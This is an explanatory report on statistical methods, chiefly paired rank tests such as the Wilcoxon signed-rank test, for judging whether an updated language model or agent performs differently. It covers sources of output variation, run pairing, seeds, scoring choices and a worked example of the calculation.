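# Paired rank tests for deciding whether a stochastic model's behaviour has changed

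## Why a change in a stochastic model needs a statistical test

A stochastic model's output depends partly on chance, so the same input can produce different outputs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are the most familiar example. Their makers and users often give them new weights, reworded instructions or cheaper hardware, and then want to know whether their behaviour has changed. Paired rank tests are one way to find out. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, takes the difference between their scores on each input, ranks the differences by size, and works out whether they lean to one side more than chance would explain. The best-known paired rank test is the signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945.

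In this report, an input is one prompt, test case or starting state that stays the same throughout. A run is one execution of the model on one input, and a score is the number a run receives, which may represent pass or fail, a rating or a rate. A version is the model together with its settings and the software that serves it, because changing the settings or software can alter the output even when the model stays the same.

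### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler draws one. At a temperature setting of 1, the sampler uses these probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 the sampler always takes the most likely one. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) reports a small test of two older models, in which gpt-4o-mini was sent the same prompts repeatedly. Distinct outputs made up 99% of the runs at temperature 0.7 and 24% at temperature 0.

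That 24% is odd, because nothing in the procedure is random at temperature 0. This happens because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He requested 1,000 completions of one prompt about Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With code that kept the order of additions the same for every batch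 size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Rounding errors this small matter only where two tokens are nearly tied, but long answers contain many such places. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one machine set-up and trailed it by 0.01 percentage points on another. Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve combinations was 9 percentage points for one reasoning model (a model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering) and under 2 points for the two models without such reasoning. Using 32 bits per number instead of the usual 16 removed almost all of the variation.

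Differences that seem to come from hardware can also come from the prompt. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes tests across three generations of GPU in which one model's prompt template inserted the current date. Sweeps that ran past midnight therefore sent different text for inputs that were supposed to be identical, and that alone made outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts.

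Agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps, pick up further variation from their surroundings. *WatchPoint* (2026) accidentally includes a rerun control, a comparison of two batches of runs from one unchanged version. It studied feedback from a simulated user, which reached the coding agent only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts in two of its test series differed only by chance. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. A second model flipped on 12.7%. The likely causes, judging by the logs, were web servers that were sometimes slow to start, commands that timed out, and file listings that arrived in a different order. Each project stopped at the first task that failed for good, so one chance failure could also fail every later task in the project, which probably inflates the count.

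Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the same thing deliberately, with ten complete runs of each of twelve set-ups on 500 software-repair tasks. Pass rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points among the ten runs of a set-up. On the whole, temperature 0 did not narrow this spread, and one agent scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting. Published improvements of two or three points that rest on one run each fall within the spread between runs. Software engineers call a test flaky when it both passes and fails on unchanged code, and Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe agent testing in those terms.

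Testers often cannot set the temperature to 0. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets the temperature can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and Anthropic rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), states that its reasoning model accepts the setting but that it has no effect.

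It is also unclear whether temperature 0 is desirable where it works. It turns a 51% preference into a certainty, so a shift from 51% to 49% looks like a complete reversal. *GYROval* (2026) cites a warning about this from the researcher Evan Miller, with a true-or-false example in which moving from temperature 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimated score.

A model's output can vary without changing its score, and only variation in the score needs a statistical test. In the experiments of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different programs for the same request at temperature 0. The programs differed only in names, comments and layout, and all were correct.

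### How far apart two batches of runs can fall

Suppose a model passes a certain test case 60% of the time and nobody changes anything. Run it ten times, count the passes, and run it ten times again. The two counts agree in only 18% of such comparisons. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of passes in ten tries, yields the rest:

| Gap between the two pass counts | Share of comparisons with no change |
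|---|---|
| 1 or more | 82% |
| 2 or more | 49% |
| 3 or more | 25% |
| 4 or more | 11% |
| 5 or more | 3.7% |

A model that passes six times before an update and eight times after may not have improved, because a gap at least that wide turns up about half the time without any update.

The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that both batches in the table have the same pass rate. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one seen; for six passes against eight it is 0.49. The significance level is the p-value at or below which the tester declares a change, and the tester has to fix it before looking at the data. The customary level is 0.05. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether compression has damaged a language model, uses this level but notes that the number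 has no deeper meaning. At 0.05, two batches of ten runs must differ by at least five passes before the tester may declare a change.

The five-pass rule raises a false alarm, declaring a change where none took place, in 3.7% of comparisons of an unchanged model. It does badly on the opposite error, a missed change. If the new version passes 40% of the time where the old one passed 60%, the gap reaches five passes in only 13% of comparisons, and the tester misses a fairly serious decline in the other 87%. That 13% is the power of the test, the probability that it detects a change of a given size. More runs increase the power, and with 100 runs on each side, a rule at the same significance level detects this decline about four times in five. A large p-value from a small test therefore gives little evidence either way.

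The table assumes a true pass rate of 60%, which no tester would know. A realistic test set also contains many inputs, each with its own unknown pass rate, and these rates tend to cluster near 0% and 100%. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3 model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. The model got 906 of them wrong every time and 524 right every time. This distribution does not resemble the bell curve that many textbook tests assume for small samples.

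Ranks and nonparametric tests deal with this. A rank is a value's position once the values are sorted by size. Differences of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 have the ranks 1, 3 and 2, and they would keep those ranks if the 0.4 were a 0.9, so one extreme value cannot dominate the result. A nonparametric test does not assume that the data follow a particular family of distributions, such as the bell curve. The simplest one counts how many scores went up and how many went down. If an update has changed nothing, each score that moved is as likely to have gone up as down. The probability that ten scores all move the same way is then 2 in 1,024, a p-value of about 0.002, and the calculation does not require a pass rate. This test does not use the sizes of the differences, but the signed-rank test uses their ranks, which keep part of that information.

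### Three questions about a change

"Has the model changed?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can disagree.

A test of whether anything changed on these inputs has the null hypothesis that, for every input in the set, the new version produces scores with the same probabilities as the old one. Its result applies only to those inputs.

A tester may want to know whether average performance has changed across a larger population of inputs, such as all the questions that customers might send. The tested inputs are then a sample from that population. The average can stay the same even when performance on individual inputs changes a lot. For example, if five of ten inputs rise from a pass rate of 0.4 to 0.8 and the other five fall from 0.8 to 0.4, the average pass rate is still 0.6.

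Deciding which inputs changed requires a separate test of each one, and the expected number of false alarms grows with the number of inputs. If a tester checks 2,000 inputs at a level of 0.05 each and none has changed, they should expect about 100 false alarms.

Cacioli's data show that a small change in an average score can hide large changes in opposite directions on individual questions. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the average score on the 2,000 questions rose by 1.6 points. Cacioli used an index from clinical psychology that divides the change on each question by the amount of change that measurement error alone would typically produce. He set aside 1,048 questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the remaining 952, 321 had reliably improved and 270 had reliably deteriorated.

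The verdicts on single questions are the least trustworthy results. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many "reliable" changes appear by chance. The Llama counts were higher than this, but the 254 apparent deteriorations between two models in Alibaba's Qwen family were not. Single runs are an even worse guide to which inputs changed. Among the questions that flipped between one run of Llama 3 and one of Llama 3.1 at temperature 0, a quarter showed no reliable change over ten runs, and single runs missed 42% of the questions that did change reliably.

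### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A well-known dispute over a changed model depended on these distinctions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of models including OpenAI's GPT-4. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was 97.6% accurate in March and 2.4% accurate in June. Many readers who already suspected that OpenAI had let the model get worse took this as proof.

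Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, found that all 500 numbers in the test set were prime. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they instead tested 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes and none with a factor below 30, so that the last digit alone could not show a number to be composite. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". They argued that neither version was really checking for divisors. The default answer had switched, and this looked like a collapse in accuracy because the original test set contained only primes. They distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a given prompt, and held that the study gave evidence of a change only in behaviour.

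Chen and colleagues revised the study in October 2023, using 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, the figures that later papers usually cite. The breakdown supports much of the criticism. Accuracy on primes still fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but accuracy on composites rose from about 70% to 99.8%. Answering "composite" to nearly every question would give the June score.

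In March, GPT-4 got 70% of composites right, which suggests some ability to tell them from primes, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's finding. The difference may be due to easy composites in the revised set, such as 16,450 and 9,175, which can be recognised from their last digit. If so, the two results are compatible, and how much skill GPT-4 lost between March and June depends on which composites we think it should recognise.

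The study's other disputed result changed in the same way. The study first counted how many of GPT-4's answers to programming problems ran as submitted, and found a drop from 52% in March to 10% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had merely wrapped its code in formatting marks. When Chen and colleagues removed the text around the code, the June version solved 70% of the problems, against 52% for March.

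The revision also includes a rerun control, which many later comparisons lack. GPT-3.5 changed its answers to 27% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions between March and June. To see how much of that was chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% reflects a difference between the versions.

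The primes needed no such control, because a drop of 95 points on 500 inputs is far beyond chance. Any sensible test would have returned a tiny p-value, correctly indicating that the answers to those inputs had changed. But no test on primes alone could show whether accuracy had changed on numbers in general, however many primes were tested. Later audits of commercial model services have used formal tests for such comparisons, but they still depend on someone choosing the inputs well.

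## Choosing the pairs, the runs and the score

Both versions should answer the same inputs, so that the tester can pair their scores on each one. A hard input lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared effect. If the old version scores 0.4 on a hard input and 1.0 on an easy one, and the new version scores 0.3 and 0.9, the difference is −0.1 on both inputs, even though each version's scores on the two inputs are 0.6 apart.

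### What pairing gains

The gain follows from a formula for variance, a measure of spread (the average squared distance from the mean). Let A and B be the scores of the two versions on a randomly chosen input. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when inputs that score high with one version tend to score high with the other. If the two versions ran on separate sets of inputs, the covariance would be zero and the two variances would add.

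Kübler and colleagues give typical figures for compressed language models. Each version passes about 50% of the questions, and the two disagree on about 10% of them. A pass-or-fail score with a 50% pass rate has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between two unrelated scores would have a variance of 0.5. The actual difference is 0 on 90% of the questions and +1 or −1 on the others, so its variance is 0.1. The covariance of the two scores is therefore 0.2.

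The standard error of the average difference measures how far the measured average typically lies from the true one. To calculate it, the tester divides the variance of the differences by the number of inputs and takes the square root. With 1,000 questions, this gives 1.0 percentage point. Ignoring the pairing gives 2.2 points, which is too large by a factor of √5. If the new version scores 3 points lower, the p-value is about 0.003 with pairing and about 0.18 without it. A tester who gave each version different questions would need 5,000 per version to match the precision of 1,000 shared ones.

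In one experiment, storing part of Llama 3.1's working memory in 8-bit numbers lowered its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points over 25,282 questions. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the drop was about four standard errors from zero. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 0.44 points, which would put the same drop less than two standard errors from zero.

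The two versions' scores covary because some inputs are harder than others. If every input had the same pass rate, one version's result on an input would not help predict the other's, and pairing would gain nothing. Real test sets rarely have such uniform pass rates. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3 gave the same verdict all ten times on 1,430 of the 2,000 questions.

The covariance can also be negative. On the mixed set of primes and composites, GPT-4 did better on primes in March 2023 and far better on composites in June. If the March and June answers are independent within each class, the published pass rates imply a covariance of about −0.07. Ignoring the pairing would make the standard error slightly too small. When both versions have answered the same inputs, the analysis should therefore be paired, whatever the sign of the covariance.

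### Run numbers

When each version runs ten times on an input, run 3 of the old version has no connection to run 3 of the new one. The run number only records the order in which the results arrived. If runs are paired by number, shuffling that order can change the test result.

Suppose the old version passes 2 of 10 runs on some input and the new version passes 8. If the runs are paired by number, a sign test counts only the pairs in which one version passes and the other fails. If both of the old version's passes are paired with passes of the new version, six pairs differ, all in favour of the new version, and the p-value is 0.03. If one is paired with a failure, seven pairs favour the new version and one favours the old, and the p-value is 0.07. If both are paired with failures, the split is eight to two and the p-value is 0.11. The same 20 results can therefore give a p-value above or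 below 0.05, depending on the arbitrary order of the runs.

For a single input, the tester should instead compare the two batches as wholes with an unpaired test. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using the signed-rank test for two systems compared within one evaluation run and the Mann-Whitney test, an unpaired rank test, for systems from separate runs.

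### Random seeds in simulators

Pairing runs by number makes sense if both versions use the same random numbers. A computer's random number generator is a deterministic procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random, so the same seed always yields the same sequence. In a simulator, the seed can fix the weather, the traffic or the starting positions. It then acts as an input, and two versions run with the same seed are tested in the same situation.

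Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the benefit of pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a learning program set taxes with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, outcomes with and without the basic income had correlations (covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1) between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from −0.052 to −0.027 for paired seeds. Treating the runs as independent widened it to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. When the two variances are similar and the correlation is ρ, paired runs estimate the difference as precisely as 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs, so 44 paired runs at a correlation of 0.9 match about 440 independent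 ones. Pairing gives no gain when the correlation is zero and is worse than using independent seeds when it is negative.

Runs that share a seed are sure to face the same conditions only if the simulator is built for it. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) simulated electric cars looking for charging stations in Rabat and Tangier, and compared versions of a learning agent with signed-rank tests on seven seeds. When they audited their own simulation, they found that one random number generator supplied both the station breakdowns and the agent's random choices. Some agents drew up to 64 numbers at each learning step, while a simple random policy drew one, so agents with the same seed moved through the sequence at different speeds and their stations broke down at different times. In all 42 supposedly matched pairs,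 the number of cars matched but the pattern of station failures did not.

The tester can fix this by giving the simulated world its own random number generator. To check the fix, the tester can run two quite different agents with the same seed and confirm that the simulator produces the same list of events for both. Moumni and colleagues used 56 runs to test whether the defect had affected their earlier comparison of reward settings. The fix did not detectably change the result, but with seven seeds they could have detected only a large effect.

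### Random seeds in language models

A seed fixes much less in a language model. For each token, one common sampling method divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains it. Suppose the old version gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the new version gives 55% and 45%. If both use the same random number, they disagree only when it falls between 0.55 and 0.60, which is 5% of the time. With separate random numbers, they would disagree 49% of the time. So for a one-word answer, a shared seed removes most of the noise.

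Longer answers lose this advantage at the first token that differs. After that, the two versions are continuing different texts, so their probabilities differ even if the versions are nearly identical. The random numbers also stop matching up. If one answer is a word longer, every later word in it is drawn with a random number that the other answer used at a different point. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) states that identical text requires the same probabilities, the same generator state and the same number of draws.

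*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) identifies a further loss in the sampling method. When probability moves from a token near the start of the line to one near the end, every boundary between the two shifts, so the same random number can select a different token even among the tokens in between, whose probabilities have not changed.

Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, measured how much of the benefit remains. They trained agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. To judge a single decision, they changed it, replayed the rest of the episode and compared the outcomes. Using one seed for the whole episode removed about 29% of the variance of the difference. Tying each random number to its turn and line, so that the two texts' random numbers line up again at the next line, removed about 57%. The benefit was largest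 for decisions with little effect, where the replay usually reproduced the original, and smallest for decisions with large effects.

They also prove a bound on how long two texts stay identical, and the same argument applies to two versions of a model. Suppose that at each token, turning one version's probabilities into the other's requires moving at most 1% of the total probability. With the sampling method of Surio and colleagues, the two answers then have at least an 82% probability of being identical over 10 tokens, but this guaranteed minimum drops to 14% over 100.

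On a hosted service, reusing a seed may not reproduce the output of even an unchanged model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports 1,000 responses to one prompt, all generated with the same seed. Most positions in the text were the same every time, but a few had several different continuations, sometimes five or more. The likely cause is small numerical variation, which also makes answers differ at temperature 0.

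Using the same seed for every input can distort the results. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), a seed shared by all the questions of a multiple-choice test pushed the answers in each pass towards the same letters. The shares of A, B, C and D varied between passes 11.8 times as much as chance would explain, against 1.03 times with independent draws. The number of correct answers did not vary more than expected because the gains and losses cancelled out, but they might not cancel out in another score. Where seeds are available, it is sensible to use a different one for each input and run, and the same set for both versions, but the analysis should not depend on the seeds having worked.

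In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked a language model with 27 billion parameters to edit its own weights. They then had the original and edited models answer the same 490 mathematics problems eight times each, with the same seeds. For each problem, they averaged the eight differences into one number, and they tested the 490 averages rather than treating the 3,920 matched answers as separate pairs. It does not matter which answers to a problem are matched, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. Using the same seeds makes the differences less noisy if it makes the answers more alike, and the test is still sound if it doesn't.

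### One difference per input

Averaging matters even more when there are no seeds. Ten runs on each of 100 inputs produce 1,000 scores per version, and software will accept them as 1,000 pairs. Kübler and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model that runs at temperature 0 and always gives the same output. Reruns then add no information, but the p-value keeps falling with each one.

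Suppose twelve inputs change their verdict after an update, eight from pass to fail and four from fail to pass. The table shows the p-values from counting the changes in each direction, treating each rerun as a new pair.

| Identical runs per input | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 80 | 40 | 0.0003 |

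With enough copies, any imbalance becomes "significant". The copies do show that those twelve verdicts really changed, but the evidence that the next input is more likely to get worse than better is still eight inputs against four. A tester who wants to know about performance on a wider population of inputs has twelve informative observations, however many times the model runs.

Above temperature 0, the reruns are no longer copies, and each one improves the estimate of the pass rate on its input. But all the runs on an input share whatever is peculiar to that input, so they do not count as new inputs. The job site Indeed shows in a July 2026 article on its engineering blog that extra runs narrow the confidence interval only down to a floor, while extra inputs can narrow it without limit.

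The remedy is to average each version's scores on each input and subtract one mean from the other. Each input then supplies one difference, however many times the model ran on it. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) follows the same rule to compare ways of training models on many data sets. It averages the results over the repeated splits of each data set, then applies the signed-rank test with the data set as the unit.

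OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B is a good example, because its evaluation software runs every question many times. It poses each question at three levels of reasoning effort and runs it eight times at each level. Kübler and colleagues used it on two sets of questions, one of graduate-level science and one of competition mathematics. The mathematics set has only 30 questions, so a count of all runs would give 720 pairs. They averaged the 24 pass-or-fail results into one score per question, which left 30 differences. They then applied a permutation test, a relative of the signed-rank test that flips the signs of the differences at random and checks how often the average comes out as extreme as the real one. Its results for both sets together were:

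| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | +0.47 | 0.76 |
| Part of working memory in 8-bit numbers | −0.16 | 0.39 |
| Context limited to 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000 | −6.96 | 0.00001 |

The unchanged model's score differed more between two evaluations than the compressed-memory model's score differed from the baseline, so the 0.16-point loss gives no reason to suspect damage. The limit on context did harm performance, with a p-value of 0.00001, the smallest that 100,000 random sign flips could produce. The rerun's p-value is above 0.5 because its score rose and the test looked only for losses. Averaging over all 24 runs mixes three settings, so a loss that occurred only at the highest reasoning effort would shrink to a third of its size in the mean. A tester who cares about one setting should compute the means for that setting alone.

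Two other ways of reducing many runs to one number are less attractive. One is to use only the first run, as *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) does in its paired tests comparing models on 226 software bugs. This is valid but discards the information in the other runs. The other is a majority vote, which scores an input as a pass if most of its runs pass. The resulting score differs from single-run accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time on every input, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. In Indeed's simulations with 200 inputs, intervals based on the majority of five runs never contained the true single-run accuracy. A majority vote also hides a fall in an input's pass rate from 95% to 60%, yet a fall from 52% to 48% can change the result. It is the right score only if the product itself takes a vote.

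### What to score

The score determines which changes the test can detect. A pass rate suits tasks with a checkable answer. Ratings suit open-ended answers, and the signed-rank test works well on them because it does not need the step from 1 to 2 to mean as much as the step from 4 to 5. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, uses the test on ratings from 1 to 5 for 585 questions that every configuration answered. Length in tokens matters for cost and speed. Refusals need a separate score, because a pass rate counts them as failures and makes a version that has only become more cautious look less able.

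The test can give different results on the same runs depending on the score. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained to use tools with its baseline, problem by problem. The signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.055 for the 3.8% gain in accuracy and one below 0.001 for the 36.3% cut in tokens. A tester who picks a score after seeing the results for several can therefore usually find something to report. With four independent scores, each tested at 0.05, an unchanged model produces at least one false alarm 19% of the time.

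The charging study of Moumni and colleagues shows how convincing such chance results can look. The change to the agent's rewards was meant to shorten the waiting time in the queue, but it had no significant effect on waiting time in any of six scenarios. In one scenario, morning traffic in Tangier, three secondary scores all got worse, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05: the share of cars that finished charging, the energy delivered and the number of cars served. The study made 24 such comparisons, and about one in twenty would fall below 0.05 by chance. The three scores also largely measure the same thing, since fewer completed charges mean less energy delivered, so together they are weaker evidence than three separate findings. None of them was significant after correction for the number of tests. The tester should therefore name one main score before seeing any results from the new version,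 and use the others only to suggest what to test later.

Graded scores should be tested as they are, without converting them to pass or fail. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 after compression to 8-bit weights, scoring its answers to factual questions from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answers. The full scores gave a p-value of 0.0014, while counting scores above 0.5 as passes and the rest as failures gave 0.047. With 4-bit weights, the p-values were 0.00001 and 0.042 respectively. Pass-or-fail tasks benefit from several runs per input because the differences can then vary in size. With one run, every difference is −1, 0 or +1, so the signed-rank test can't rank the nonzero differences by size. With ten runs, the differences can take 21 values.

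Software often does the scoring, and pairing protects against some of its errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, had pairs of models reply to the same 10,000 forum posts, and used lists of phrases to detect whether a reply hedged, challenged the previous speaker or corrected a misunderstanding. If a list misses a tenth of the hedges whichever model wrote them, both rates fall in the same proportion, and the comparison still shows correctly which model hedges more. Pairing does not remove an error that affects one side of the comparison more than the other. In Indeed's tests on biology questions, an older Llama model scored 63.6% when it answered directly and 46.2% when it reasoned first. But the grading program could not read the format of 31% of the reasoned answers, against 2% of the direct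 ones, so the grading may account for much of the drop. Formatting also distorted the scores of GPT-4's code answers in 2023.

It helps to check the scorer before the comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared their phrase lists with a language model's judgements on 30,000 cases, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For their main group of models, agreement was 0.70 for hedging, 0.05 for challenges and 0.01 for corrections, and they based their main claim only on the hedging results. It also helps to decide which part of the output to score. A Llama model trained to reason at length hedged in 93.3% of its replies when they scored the full text, and in 22.2% when they scored only the final paragraph.

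Rules for missing and unfinished answers belong in the same plan. In that study, one model sometimes produced its reasoning but no reply, in 16 to 33% of cases. Zhang and colleagues left those cases out, then checked that counting them as zero did not reverse the main finding. Fan and colleagues counted any answer still unfinished at 16,384 tokens as wrong. Their edited model improved from 57.2% to 63.8% and ran out of tokens less often. The gain might have been larger or smaller with a different token limit.

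### Collecting the runs

Both versions should run equally often on each input, since unequal counts make one mean noisier than the other and can distort the test. They should also run at the same time. If the old version runs on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, the test can't separate the effects of the day from the effects of the version. The date in the prompt changes, the servers may be busier, and a website that an agent visits may respond more slowly. Adding runs does not help, because all of Tuesday's runs share Tuesday's conditions.

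Interleaving solves this. For each input, the tester runs the two versions one after the other, picks at random which goes first, and spreads the repeats over several hours or days. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memory, similarly runs both sides of each comparison on the same server for a given seed and rotates the servers from seed to seed, so that no version benefits from a faster or quieter machine. Its plan also fixed in advance the number of seeds and the conditions for extending one comparison from eight seeds to eleven.

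Interleaving requires both versions to be available, but a provider may withdraw the old one on the day the new one arrives, leaving the tester with only stored scores for comparison. In that case it helps to have already run the old version in two batches some days apart, as a rerun control. A change after the update has to be clearly larger than the difference between those two batches.

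## Calculating the signed-rank test

Suppose a tester has run the old and new versions of a model several times on each of ten inputs and graded every run from 0 to 100. The table gives each version's mean grade on each input. Each difference is the new mean minus the old one, so a negative difference means the new version did worse on that input.

| Input | Old | New | Difference | Rank by size |
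|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 65 | −7 | 7 |
| 2 | 81 | 78 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 64 | 66 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 90 | 80 | −10 | 9 |
| 5 | 55 | 49 | −6 | 6 |
| 6 | 77 | 76 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | 68 | 73 | +5 | 5 |
| 8 | 85 | 74 | −11 | 10 |
| 9 | 59 | 55 | −4 | 4 |
| 10 | 70 | 62 | −8 | 8 |

The average score fell from 72.1 to 67.8, with scores falling on eight inputs and rising on two. The signed-rank test calculates how often changes across ten inputs would be at least this lopsided if the update had changed nothing.

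Frank Wilcoxon described the calculation in a 1945 paper. The tester first ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest (the 1-point loss on input 6) to 10 for the largest (the 11-point loss on input 8). The tester then adds up the ranks of the gains and of the losses separately. The gains have ranks 2 and 5, so the positive rank sum is 7. The losses have the other eight ranks, so the negative rank sum is 48. Ten ranks always add up to 55, so either sum determines the other and the test needs only one. If nothing has changed, each sum should be near 27.5.

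The ranks account for the sizes of the changes. If the two gains had been the largest changes, there would still be eight losses and two gains, but the positive rank sum would be 9 + 10 = 19 and the p-value would be 0.43 instead of 0.037.

### Counting sign patterns

To find the p-value, the tester needs to know which rank sums chance alone produces, and how often. If the update changed nothing, the labels "old" and "new" on an input are interchangeable. Swapping them would turn the −7 on input 1 into +7, and the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand. So each difference keeps its size and gets its sign from the toss of a fair coin, separately for every input. (The same holds under the weaker assumption that the differences are symmetric about zero.)

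With few inputs, you can list every possible set of signs. *Rank based tests*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, does this for five values whose positive rank sum is 13 and negative rank sum is 2. Of the 32 sign patterns, 6 give a result at least this uneven in either direction, so the p-value is 6/32, or 0.19.

Each sign pattern is a choice of which ranks are positive. Ten inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns, and only those whose positive ranks sum to 7 or less matter here.

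| Positive rank sum | Which ranks are positive | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3; 1+2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4; 1+3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5; 1+4; 2+3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6; 1+5; 2+4; 1+2+3 | 4 |
| 7 | 7; 1+6; 2+5; 3+4; 1+2+4 | 5 |

That makes 19 patterns, so if nothing has changed, the probability of a fall at least this marked is 19/1,024, or 0.019. This is the one-sided p-value. An update can also improve a model, and by symmetry another 19 patterns are at least as lopsided in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 38/1,024, or 0.037, and a tester who chose a significance level of 0.05 would conclude that the model had changed. The one-sided value is appropriate only if the tester decided before seeing the data to look for a fall and ignore any gain.

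With ten inputs, the p-value is just below 0.05 (50/1,024, or 0.049) when the smaller of the two rank sums is 8, and 0.064 when it is 9. The smaller sum in the example is 7, only one below the limit of 8. If the gain on input 7 had been 7.5 points instead of 5, its rank would have risen from 5 to 7 and the positive rank sum from 7 to 9.

### Larger samples

Listing patterns by hand soon becomes hopeless, since 50 inputs have about 1.1 quadrillion of them. But the tester needs only the number of patterns for each rank sum, and a short recursion gives that. Let N(n, s) be the number of ways to choose some of the ranks 1 to n so that they add up to s. Each choice either leaves out the largest rank, n, or includes it. If it leaves n out, the ranks 1 to n − 1 must supply the whole of s. If it includes n, they must supply the remaining s − n. So

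N(n, s) = N(n − 1, s) + N(n − 1, s − n),

starting from N(0, 0) = 1, with every impossible sum counting as 0. The first rows, for sums up to 7, are:

| Ranks available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
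| 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The last row adds up to 19. Adding the ranks 8, 9 and 10 doesn't change it, because none of them can be part of a sum of 7 or less. For 50 inputs, the full table takes about 22,000 additions, which a computer does almost instantly.

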